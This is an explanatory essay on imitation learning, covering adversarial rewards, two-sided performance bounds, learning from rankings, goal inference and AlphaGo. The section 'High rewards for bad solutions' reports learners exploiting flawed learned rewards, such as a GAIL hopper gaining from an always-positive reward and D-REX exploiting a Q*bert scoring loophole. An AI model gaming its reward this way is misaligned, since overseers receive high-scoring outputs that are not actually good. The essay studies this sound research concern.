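| B | 0.199 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.18 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −4.6 | −0.68 | 1 |

The learner's average AIRL reward is −0.41. Method A earns well above that and gains probability. Method B earns almost exactly the average, so its probability hardly changes at first, and Method C loses a lot of probability. With the outcome reward, every attempt earns the average, so training doesn't push the learner away from any of the three methods.

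The penalty on C lasts only as long as the learner overuses it. If the learner's use of C fell to one attempt in 10,000, the reward for C would become log(0.001/0.0001), or +2.3, and training would make the learner use C more often. Its use settles at one in 1,000, the experts' rate. If the experts had never used C, the ratio would be zero and a perfect critic would give any use of it a reward of minus infinity, as *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) points out for AIRL. GAIL's reward can't fall below log ½, about −0.69. The paper suggests that this floor may help when the demonstrators are human, since a learner may be unable to match people exactly. But the gentler penalty doesn't change the optimum, because the average GAIL reward is also at most zero and reaches zero only when q equals p.

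Now suppose that A and B each solve 70% of problems and C solves 95%. The learner uses C a tenth of the time, so it solves 72.5% of problems overall, while the experts solve just over 70%. The rewards in the AIRL and GAIL columns don't change, because they depend only on how often each side uses each method. Letting the critic see which answers are right makes no difference either, provided that each method works as often for the learner as for the experts. The success rate then multiplies both p and q, so it cancels out of their ratio. If training succeeds completely, the learner almost stops using C, and its score drops from 72.5% to about 70%.

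Discarding the experts' wrong solutions before training would help, because a wrong answer would then show that a solution came from the learner. But this requires a way to check answers, and the reward would still be biased against method C. For the learner in the table, a correct solution would receive about +0.64 if it used method A and about −4.2 if it used method C.

### A guarantee that works in both directions

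Older results in imitation learning reach a similar conclusion without an ideal critic. In *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the critic chooses from a class F of scoring functions, such as how often a solution uses method C or how many lines it has. The critic picks the function on which the learner and the experts differ most, and the learner changes its policy to reduce that difference.

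Swamy and colleagues require that F be closed under negation, so that whenever it contains f it also contains −f. Suppose that training has succeeded to within ε, so that for every f in F,

(learner's average of f) − (experts' average of f) ≤ ε

Suppose also that F contains the true reward r, although nobody knows which function it is. Setting f = −r gives J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ ε, so the learner is at most ε worse than the experts. Swamy and colleagues prove this bound, which is the one the field wanted. Setting f = r gives J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ ε, so the learner is also at most ε better. If ε is one percentage point and the experts score 70%, the learner must finish between 69% and 71%, below the 72.5% it scored before training.

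The class includes negations because the developer doesn't know which differences from the experts are good. If the learner uses C more than the experts do, the developer can't tell from the demonstrations whether that is an improvement or a fault. A class closed under negation requires the difference to go away in either case, so it limits how much better the learner can do than the experts as well as how much worse.

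Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments show that the matching is indiscriminate. Their method describes driving by features such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. It then looks for a policy whose average feature values are close to the expert's. If the two sets of averages are within ε of each other, the two drivers' total rewards are also within ε, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one.

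Abbeel and Ng tried this on several driving styles, each from a two-minute demonstration in a simulator. When the style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, the collision feature averaged 0.060 for the demonstrator and 0.054 for the learned policy. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the averages were 0.117 and 0.133. These demonstrators crashed on purpose, but the method can't distinguish deliberate collisions from mistakes, so it would also have copied the collisions of a driver who was bad at avoiding them.

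Their main theorem guarantees only that the learner's performance is at most ε below the expert's, though in their conclusion they promise performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's. Their proof bounds the absolute difference, so the policy that matches the expert's features can be better by at most ε. However, the algorithm produces a series of policies, and a person may inspect them and choose one. That person could pick a policy that beats the expert by more than ε, but would do so by judging the driving, which adds information that the demonstrations lack.

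The two-sided form is common in later work. In *DITTO*, DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play Atari video games by imitation inside a learned simulation, and their theory also bounds the absolute difference between the expert's score and the learner's. Part of the bound is proportional to the total variation distance, which for the three methods is half the sum of the gaps between the experts' and the learner's use of each. This distance is 0.2 for the learner in the table, so on a single problem its chance of success could be at most 20 percentage points above or below the experts'. Both limits shrink to zero as the learner approaches the experts' mix.

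### Freezing the reward

In the setup described so far, the critic is retrained every time the learner changes, but developers often skip this step. In standard RLHF, as Sun and van der Schaar describe it, developers freeze the reward model before training the policy on it.

If a developer freezes the AIRL rewards in the table at +0.29, −0.41 and −4.6, the learner is maximising an average of fixed numbers. Its best policy is then to use A every time, which earns 0.29, while the experts' own mix earns only 0.14. So the claim that no policy earns a higher average reward than the demonstrators' holds while the reward is still being retrained, but not once it is frozen. Even then, the learner earns more only by dropping B and C, not by finding a new strategy.

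The result also depends on when the rewards are frozen, because they reflect which methods the learner was underusing at that moment. If the learner had been using A and B about as often as the experts but C only once in 10,000 attempts, the frozen rewards would be close to zero for A and B and +2.3 for C. The learner would end up using only C, even if C never solved a problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned of the same effect in image generation, where a generator trained too long against an outdated critic collapses onto a narrow range of outputs. Swamy and colleagues blame a fixed critic for the sharp loss of performance that other researchers found in SQIL, an imitation method with hard-coded rewards. DeMoss and colleagues deliberately use a fixed reward based on similarity to the expert's states, and note that it makes the learner seek out the states the expert visits most instead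 of reproducing the expert's whole distribution of states.

A KL penalty makes freezing the reward much safer, because the best policy is then the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). If the reference is the learner in the table and β is 1, method A gets 0.6 × (0.8/0.6) = 0.8, and the other two methods also match the experts' proportions exactly. If β is 0.1, the learner uses A more than 99.9% of the time. So whether a frozen reward reproduces the experts' proportions or exaggerates their favourite method depends on the developer's choice of β.

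These calculations assume that the frozen critic scored every attempt correctly. In practice, as DeMoss and colleagues point out, a learned reward can fail to generalise beyond the situations the expert visited. A learner that trains against it for long enough may find attempts that the critic wrongly scores as excellent. The learner is then no longer imitating the demonstrators, but there's no reason to expect its new attempts to be good.

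### Earning the same reward without copying

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that copying experts is often a needlessly hard way to learn to answer correctly. A mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach, wording or punctuation. A learner needs to produce only one, and can ignore how often a particular expert would have chosen each.

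Answering questions correctly and reproducing a given demonstrator's habits can require very different amounts of training data. Suppose there are infinitely many questions and every answer to every question is correct. Full marks then require no training data, but no finite amount is enough to reproduce the demonstrator's habits, because there will always be questions on which nobody has seen that demonstrator's preferences.

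Their alternative to copying starts from a list of possible marking schemes, each of which says which answers to a question count as correct. The true scheme is on the list, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. In the simplest version every demonstration is correct, and the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Give every scheme a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, give the answer whose supporting schemes have the greatest total weight.
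3. Look at the expert's answer to the same question and drop every scheme that would mark it wrong.
4. Double the weight of every remaining scheme that would have marked the learner's own answer wrong.

The learner never finds out whether its answer was correct, yet it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of schemes. With 1,024 schemes, that is ten mistakes, however many questions it faces. The learner always gives the answer with the most weight behind it, so the weight added by doubling never exceeds the weight removed, and the total never grows. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of N.

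Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, has no such guarantee. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which each question has two possible answers and the demonstrator always gives the first. One scheme for marking answers accepts only the first, and another accepts both. Both schemes fit the demonstrations, so a learner that maximises likelihood over all the policies they allow may give the second answer to every new question. If the stricter scheme is correct, all those answers are wrong. A real language model would probably pick up the pattern and keep giving the first answer, so the example is better read as showing what maximum likelihood fails to guarantee than as predicting what SFT will do.

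The result removes the need to copy the experts, but it doesn't provide a reason to depart from them. In the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100, suppose the demonstrators always keep a running total and the list has two marking schemes, one that accepts only running totals and one that accepts any sound method. Every demonstration is consistent with both. Both schemes accept a running total but only one accepts pairing, so the learner keeps a running total. If the strict scheme had never been on the list, pairing would have had equal support from the start. The learner's freedom to use another method therefore comes from prior knowledge about which kinds of marking are plausible, which the demonstrations don't provide.

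Prior knowledge of this kind also removes the upper half of the two-sided bound. A list of plausible marking schemes need not include their negations, so Joshi and colleagues guarantee only that the learner won't fall far short of the demonstrator.

Nobody can yet run this procedure on a language model. It stores a weight for every scheme, and if the schemes are all the possible settings of a neural reward model, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem. They point out that the procedure shares its general plan with methods that alternate between finding a reward that separates the learner from the expert and training the learner on that reward.

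### What the derivation assumes

The algebra requires a critic that can detect any difference between p and q. In the case where C solves 95% of problems, the experts are right 70% of the time and the learner 72.5%. If the critic judges each attempt only by whether the answer is right, a right answer earns log(0.700/0.725), about −0.035, and a wrong one earns about +0.087. This critic doesn't penalize method C itself, but the learner still loses reward for being more accurate than the experts. If the experts had never made a mistake, the same critic would push the learner toward perfect accuracy by any method. RARO comes close to this on Countdown, because its maximum-likelihood objective covers only the experts' answers and GPT-5 had solved every problem in the training set.

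An unrestricted critic would not be useful in practice, because p is unknown and the critic has only a finite set of demonstrations. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 demonstrations uses C, and a critic trained on such a set could not learn that experts ever use it. Long traces make this worse, since two experts will hardly ever write the same one word for word. An unrestricted critic could memorise the demonstrations and label everything else as the learner's, including new work by the same experts. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this kind of overfitting and alternated short bursts of training for the two networks instead of training the critic to its optimum each time. Real critics have to generalise from the demonstrations, so whether a critic penalises C depends partly on whether it treats C as similar to A and B.

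Training also has to run until the learner has matched the experts. Goodfellow and colleagues prove convergence for networks of unlimited capacity that improve by sufficiently small updates, and say that real networks lack this guarantee. If a developer stops early, the learner may still use C in, say, 3% of attempts, thirty times the experts' rate. But this use of C is left over from the learner's earlier behavior, and the reward was still reducing it when training stopped.

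Finally, the imitation reward must be the only signal. Suppose the developer adds a verifier that gives a reward of λ for each correct answer, and C still solves 95% of problems while the other two methods each solve 70%. The best policy then uses each method in proportion to the experts' rate multiplied by exp(λ × success rate). With λ at 10, the learner uses C in about 1.2% of attempts. C becomes as common as A when λ is about 27, and at 40 the learner uses it about 96% of the time. λ has to be this large because the experts used C so rarely.

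## How a learner can surpass its demonstrators

Researchers have found several ways for a learner to surpass its demonstrators. All of them add information that the demonstrations lack, such as a ranking of the attempts or an assumption about how experts make mistakes. Some additions only help the learner do the experts' work more accurately, while others let it find its own methods.

### Knowing which differences are improvements

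In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire removed the upper half of the two-sided bound by assuming that the developer knows whether each feature is good or bad. On a road, for example, speed is good and collisions are bad, even if nobody can say how much speed is worth one collision.

Let μ(π) be the list of a policy's average feature values, with each feature written so that more of it is better. The true reward is a weighted average of the features. Its weights w are unknown, but none of them is negative. The learner then looks for the policy that achieves

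v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E)]

The least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the expert. So v* is the largest margin by which a policy can beat the expert on every feature at once. It can't be negative, because the learner could always copy the expert. Syed and Schapire prove that their algorithm achieves at least the expert's score plus v*, minus a small error. This is a lower bound, so the algorithm may score higher.

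Syed and Schapire tested their learner in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed, ignored collisions and had 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's matching method had the same collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's learner drove just as fast but had only 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Syed and Schapire's learner then drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

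The learner drove the same way when it had no demonstrator, so its driving came entirely from the known directions and not from the bad driver. The fast driver made the learner's driving worse. The learner had to match that driver's top speed in case speed was all that mattered, which led to collisions that it avoided when it had no expert to match.

This method can lift both ceilings. Suppose the developer knows that slips and extra steps are bad when adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Pairing the numbers carefully produces fewer slips and takes fewer steps than keeping a running total, so a learner that can do it should switch to pairing even if no demonstrator ever did. But the developer has to be right about which features are good and which are bad. Syed and Schapire point out that a developer who is unsure about a feature should include both it and its negation. Doing this for every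 feature makes v* zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. Few features of an essay are reliably good or bad, since an extra paragraph or an unusual step may be an improvement or a mistake.

### Extrapolating from ranked attempts

A developer who can't say which features are good may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of an attempt. If the totals for attempts i and j are Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network's probability that j is the better one is

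exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Training raises the probability of the correct ranking. The developer then freezes the reward and trains a policy on it by RL.

An ordinary imitation reward has to make the demonstrations look nearly optimal. A reward learned from rankings has to reflect what makes some demonstrations better than others, so it may also give higher scores to solutions better than any of them. For example, if every demonstration of addition contains between one and five mistakes, a reward that falls with each mistake will be highest for a solution with none, which nobody demonstrated.

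Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, a partly trained RL agent supplied 12 demonstrations of varying quality, ranked by their true scores. The reward network received the screen images with the score and remaining lives hidden, and in most games it learned from 6,000 pairs of short clips. A new agent then trained for 50 million frames on the learned reward alone. The table gives true game scores, which for T-REX and GAIL come from the best of three training runs.

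| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. The exception was Hero, where it scored zero. These results are strong evidence that the demonstrators' scores don't limit the learner's when rankings are available. In Pong, T-REX improved on the demonstrations but still lost on average, because the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won.

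The rankings don't have to be perfect. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the demonstrations, and the workers agreed with the true ranking on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With demonstrations by human novices, ranked by true score, it beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

A follow-up method, D-REX, doesn't need a human ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first train a policy to copy the demonstrator, then make it act at random some fraction of the time. The more random actions an attempt contains, the lower it ranks. This assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that noise makes the policy's performance steadily worse, which was roughly true in their nine tasks.

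D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of these tasks. Its average improvement on the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where the gain was enormous. It failed in Pong, averaging −9.5 against the demonstrator's 3.7.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether noise always lowers performance steadily in more complex domains, which could include written reasoning. A few random tokens turn a proof into nonsense, so a reward trained on such examples might learn to do little more than detect nonsense.

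Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which the learner is certain to beat its demonstrator:

(best possible score − demonstrator's score) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The term d measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best possible policy, e is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each further step into the future. If γ is 0.99, the last term is 200 times e, so with an error of 0.01 the condition holds only if the demonstrator falls more than two points short of the best possible score. A bad teacher is therefore easier to surpass than a good one. But the condition is hard to check, because e covers every situation, including those that no demonstrator ever reached.

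Whether rankings also let the learner find better strategies than its demonstrators' depends on what the reward network learns from them. Pairing can earn a high reward if the network learns to count slips, but it earns nothing if the network learns to check each subtotal against the one before, because pairing has no subtotals.

In Q*bert, T-REX's agent learned to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations. However, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, so the agent may have found this strategy by luck rather than because the reward had captured the aim of the game.

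### Averaging out independent mistakes

If demonstrators make different mistakes, a learner can surpass them without any ranking. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games. Three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

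The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, while near zero it almost always picks the most likely move. At near-zero temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

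Zhang and colleagues explain this theoretically. A model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. If all the experts face the same questions and contribute equally to the data, sampling from those probabilities gives the model an expected score equal to the experts' average, which can't exceed the best expert's score. Always choosing the most likely answer instead works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at low enough temperatures exactly when the majority vote does.

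The vote wins in two worked examples. In one, a single expert is right except for occasional random answers. In the other, each of several experts is right in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of the areas.

The demonstrator who slips in one of every thousand additions fits the first case. At each line, the model gives the correct subtotal a probability of 99.9%, so a model that always writes the most likely token never slips, and its accuracy rises from 91% to 100%. This works only if the slips are random. If most demonstrators forget to add 57, the model will leave it out too.

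In chess, the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. One would expect this if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players make less varied mistakes. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In positions common enough to compare, moves were less varied in the data with stronger players. But most middlegame positions occur only once, so this comparison leaves out much of the game.

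Voting can let a model score higher than its demonstrators, but it further restricts the model to their common strategies. If 98% of the demonstrators add numbers by keeping a running total and 2% by pairing them, the most likely first step is "1 + 2", and a model at low temperature never pairs, however well pairing works. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of a model producing solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

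In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can outdo the people it imitates. They created simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so the models could not already know the facts. When 100 experts were each right about 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly.

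Real experts often share misconceptions, and voting fails when they do. A model can still do well if the experts write mostly about what they know. With enough experts of this kind, Abreu and colleagues got nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

They also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the model would be asked where the company's founder was born. The model got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. But it was applying a familiar method to a new combination of facts, since the training data contained up to 80,000 examples of linking two facts in this way. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which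 breaking the strategy ceiling would require.

The models in both papers learned by predicting text, without a reward. An ideal critic leads the learner to the same distribution as text prediction does, so lowering the temperature should also help a model trained on an imitation-derived reward. The temperature has to be lowered after training, because during training the critic could penalise the learner for making too few mistakes.

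### Separating goals from mistakes

Experts also make systematic mistakes, which don't average out. To correct them, a learner has to work out what the experts were trying to do and where they fell short.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that this is the central difficulty. He imagines unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to use these to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, and says it is still unsolved.

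A perfect model of an expert also predicts the expert's mistakes, so acting on it takes the learner "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better, the learner needs a model of the expert's errors that specifies which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

The error models in use are simple, and most treat people as rational agents whose choices contain some random noise. Majority voting relies on the same assumption. Christiano thinks such a model can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing all of human behaviour.

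Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They describe a person as a reward R together with a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the behaviour that everyone can observe. An expert who always keeps a running total fits at least four explanations:

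- The expert wants the right total with little effort but never thinks of pairing.
- The expert wants to write running totals and is perfectly good at it.
- The expert wants to avoid running totals and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The expert wants nothing and keeps running totals out of habit.

All four predict the same next line in every situation, but they differ in what a learner should do. The learner should pair the numbers under the first, copy the expert under the second, and do anything except copy under the third. Under the fourth, it makes no difference what the learner does.

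The general result is easy to prove. For any reward, one can define a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour, so every reward is consistent with that behaviour. Watching the expert solve more problems doesn't rule any out, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows what the expert would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program for a sensible explanation can also generate the expert's behaviour, and declaring that behaviour to be the goal takes only a little more code. The second, third and fourth explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes very little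 code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the others, because it has to describe human biases in detail. Their evidence includes people's disagreements about what counts as rational.

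In the second explanation, the reward is 1 for doing what the expert did and 0 for anything else. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it gives credit only for copying them. It is close to the step-similarity reward that developers already use to train language models.

People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so none of this shows that people's goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Developers can also supply such assumptions, including known feature directions, rankings and random noise.

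A language model may also have absorbed some of them from text in which people criticise each other's reasoning. RARO's critic, for instance, could already check arithmetic before it saw any demonstrations. An accurate error model would lift both ceilings, because it could recognise that failing to think of pairing is a mistake. It is much less clear where to get one for research that experts find hard.

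### Adding a second signal

Developers can also keep the imitation-derived reward unchanged and add another reward to it. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, trained a driver in a racing simulator from 20 human demonstrations. They added a bonus for speed to the reward learned from the demonstrations, reasoning that it is often easier to specify a few goals than a complete reward. The learner drove an average distance of 1,227 before crashing or reaching the time limit, compared with 1,204 for the human driver and 1,124 for a learner trained without the bonus.

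So the bonus took the learner from below its demonstrator to slightly above, but the 2% lead could easily be chance. The critic was still rewarding the learner for driving like the human. A fixed imitation term keeps doing this throughout training, so the second reward has to be large to outweigh it.

One solution is to reduce the imitation term as the learner improves. Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, did this with agents that move around a grid to reach a goal. Their reward is

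r = r_outcome + λ · τ · r_imitation

where r_outcome is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. In each training episode, τ is either 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 equals the learner's current failure rate. A learner that succeeds 80% of the time therefore receives the imitation reward in only 20% of episodes. The learner also receives τ as an input, so it can imitate the expert when τ is 1 and do something else when it is 0.

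In some of the experiments, the learner could make moves that the expert couldn't. For example, the expert might move only up, down, left and right, while the learner could also move diagonally. A diagonal move is often better, but it lets the critic distinguish the learner from the expert. When the imitation term faded, these learners reached the goal in about 15% fewer steps than when it stayed constant. In a three-dimensional game, the reduction was about 20% for a learner that could press several buttons at once, while the expert could press only one.

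This is good evidence that fading the imitation term lets a learner find better strategies than its demonstrators', at least in simple environments. The imitation reward was still useful, because Żołna and colleagues had designed the tasks so that an agent trained only on success and failure would never learn them. With the imitation reward, the learner came to succeed often enough to learn from the outcomes.

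For a language model, a verifier can supply the second signal, as in rePIRL. No verifier covers essays or research plans, so their second signal would have to be partial, like InfoGAIL's speed bonus. A check for factual errors could make an essay more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether a new argument was good.

### High rewards for bad solutions

Once a learner moves beyond the demonstrations, it depends on a reward that nobody has tested there. The learned reward of an attempt is its true quality plus an error. Training keeps this error small near the demonstrations, but little constrains it further away. RL selects for attempts with a high learned reward, whether that reward comes from high quality or a large positive error.

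To see how much this matters, suppose that true quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 for both familiar and unfamiliar attempts. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar attempts and 3 for unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar attempts | Unfamiliar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a learned reward of 5 or more | About 1 in 250,000 | About 1 in 18 |
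| Average true quality when the learned reward is 5 | 4 | 0.5 |

A learner searching for a reward of 5 will therefore almost always find it among the unfamiliar attempts, where high rewards are easiest to find. The reward is also least reliable there, so a 5 is very weak evidence that an attempt is good. More training makes this problem worse unless the reward also improves. Some of the unfamiliar attempts are excellent, but the learned reward is a poor guide to which ones.

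The Atari experiments contain mild examples. T-REX's reward for Pong was higher for long, undecided games because, among poor players, longer games had been correlated with better play. That correlation stopped being useful once the agent could keep a rally going. *Imitating the Imperfect* criticises both T-REX and D-REX for training a policy on a fixed reward, since the policy can reach situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

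Rewards from a critic can also have flaws. Żołna and colleagues point out that a common form of the imitation reward is always positive, so an agent may walk around the goal without reaching it, because finishing would end the reward. They subtract an average value to prevent this.

The same flaw can sometimes raise a score. In the D-REX experiments, GAIL averaged 2,700 on a simulated hopping robot, while the best demonstration scored 1,168. A reward that is always positive could explain the result, because the robot collects more of it the longer it stays upright, and a robot that doesn't fall can keep moving forward. If so, GAIL beat its demonstrator because the flaw in its reward happened to suit the task.

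Developers can limit exploitation by retraining the critic as the learner changes. Once the learner starts repeating a trick, the critic learns to recognise it as the learner's work and the reward disappears. But the critic would treat a better method the same way. A KL penalty has a similar effect, because it penalises all unfamiliar outputs, good or bad. These safeguards work by keeping the learner close to the demonstrators, so relaxing them to allow better strategies also allows more exploitation.

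It can be hard to tell a real discovery from an exploited error. In Q*bert, D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points and scored over 22,000, while the best demonstration scored 850. Whether this is a brilliant strategy or cheating depends on whether the goal is only a high score or to play the game as its designers intended. Brown and colleagues knew what the agent had achieved because the game kept its own score. For an essay or a research plan, there would be only the learned reward, which would be high for both a real discovery and an exploited error.

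## What the Go and StarCraft programs show

In a board game the rules decide who won, so a player can test an unfamiliar strategy without relying on anyone's opinion of it. That makes games a good place to check whether learning from human experts limits how well a program can play. The usual example is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, which Google's AI company DeepMind had trained partly on human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had never trained on a human game, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

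Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the new method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that programs based on RL can do much better than those relying on human expertise. But the earlier AlphaGo also used RL that rewarded only winning, so the result does not show that a reward for winning beat a reward for imitation. Human games gave AlphaGo a starting point, and the two programs also differed in several ways unrelated to human data.

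### AlphaGo's human starting point

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its policy first learned by imitation, predicting human moves from 160,000 games between strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, on the online Go server KGS. On positions held back from training, it predicted the human move 57% of the time.

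RL then started from a copy of this imitation policy, which played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no term for resembling a human player. After about 1.3 million games, the RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. It then played another 30 million games, and a second network, the value network, was trained on them to estimate who would win from a given position.

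During a match, AlphaGo also looks ahead. It runs many simulations of how the game might continue, and at each position in a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, and P is the probability a policy gives the move. N is the number of simulations that passed through the position, n is the number that chose this move, and c is a constant. At the end of each simulated line, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast game played to the end. When the search ends, it plays the move it simulated most often.

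Silver and colleagues got better results when P came from the imitation policy than when it came from the RL policy, even though the RL policy was the stronger player. They presume that this is because people choose from a diverse set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. If P puts nearly all its weight on one move and that move is bad, the search is slow to shift to others. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the RL policy's games than on the imitation policy's. So AlphaGo used human habits to select which moves to examine and estimates of winning to choose among them.

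The human suggestions mattered a great deal. When Silver and colleagues replaced the imitation policy with a much simpler one based on small patterns of stones, AlphaGo's Elo rating on a single machine fell from 2,890 to 2,077. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

These suggestions lose their influence as the search goes on. Suppose that after 10,000 simulations, a favourite move with a P of 60% has received 9,000 of them, and a move with a P of 0.01% has received none. Leaving out c, the second term of the formula is 0.6 × 100 / 9,001, or about 0.007, for the favourite and 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.01, for the untried move. The search will now choose the untried move unless the favourite has a better evaluation, and if the results are good, Q soon outweighs P. A constant KL penalty doesn't fade like this, however long training lasts.

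*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that AlphaGo's imitation policy put the chance of a human playing the program's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol at about 1 in 10,000. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) treats the move as a sign that AlphaGo could go beyond mimicking experts.

### Copying its own search

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs: the move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win. The network starts with random settings. At each position in a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and plays a move according to how often the search chose each one. Let π be these search probabilities and z the eventual result of the game. Apart from a small term that discourages overfitting, training minimises

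(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The second part is essentially the SFT objective, with the program's own search supplying the demonstrations. Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks better moves than the network would on its own. Once the network learns to match those moves, a search that uses it becomes stronger too.

AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates throughout its training, but imitation sets no fixed limit on how well it can play, because its demonstrator, the search, keeps improving. That improvement depends on knowing who won each game. Without the first part of the formula, which trains the network to predict the winner, the search would have no sound way to judge the positions it reaches, and its moves might be no better than those the network would choose without searching.

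Silver and colleagues examined the games that AlphaGo Zero played during training. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. Over the following days it discovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play. After 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was one common in professional games, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", long chains of captures that people learn early. So a reward for winning led the program to many of the experts' strategies, in a different order from human learners, and then to new strategies that replaced some of them.

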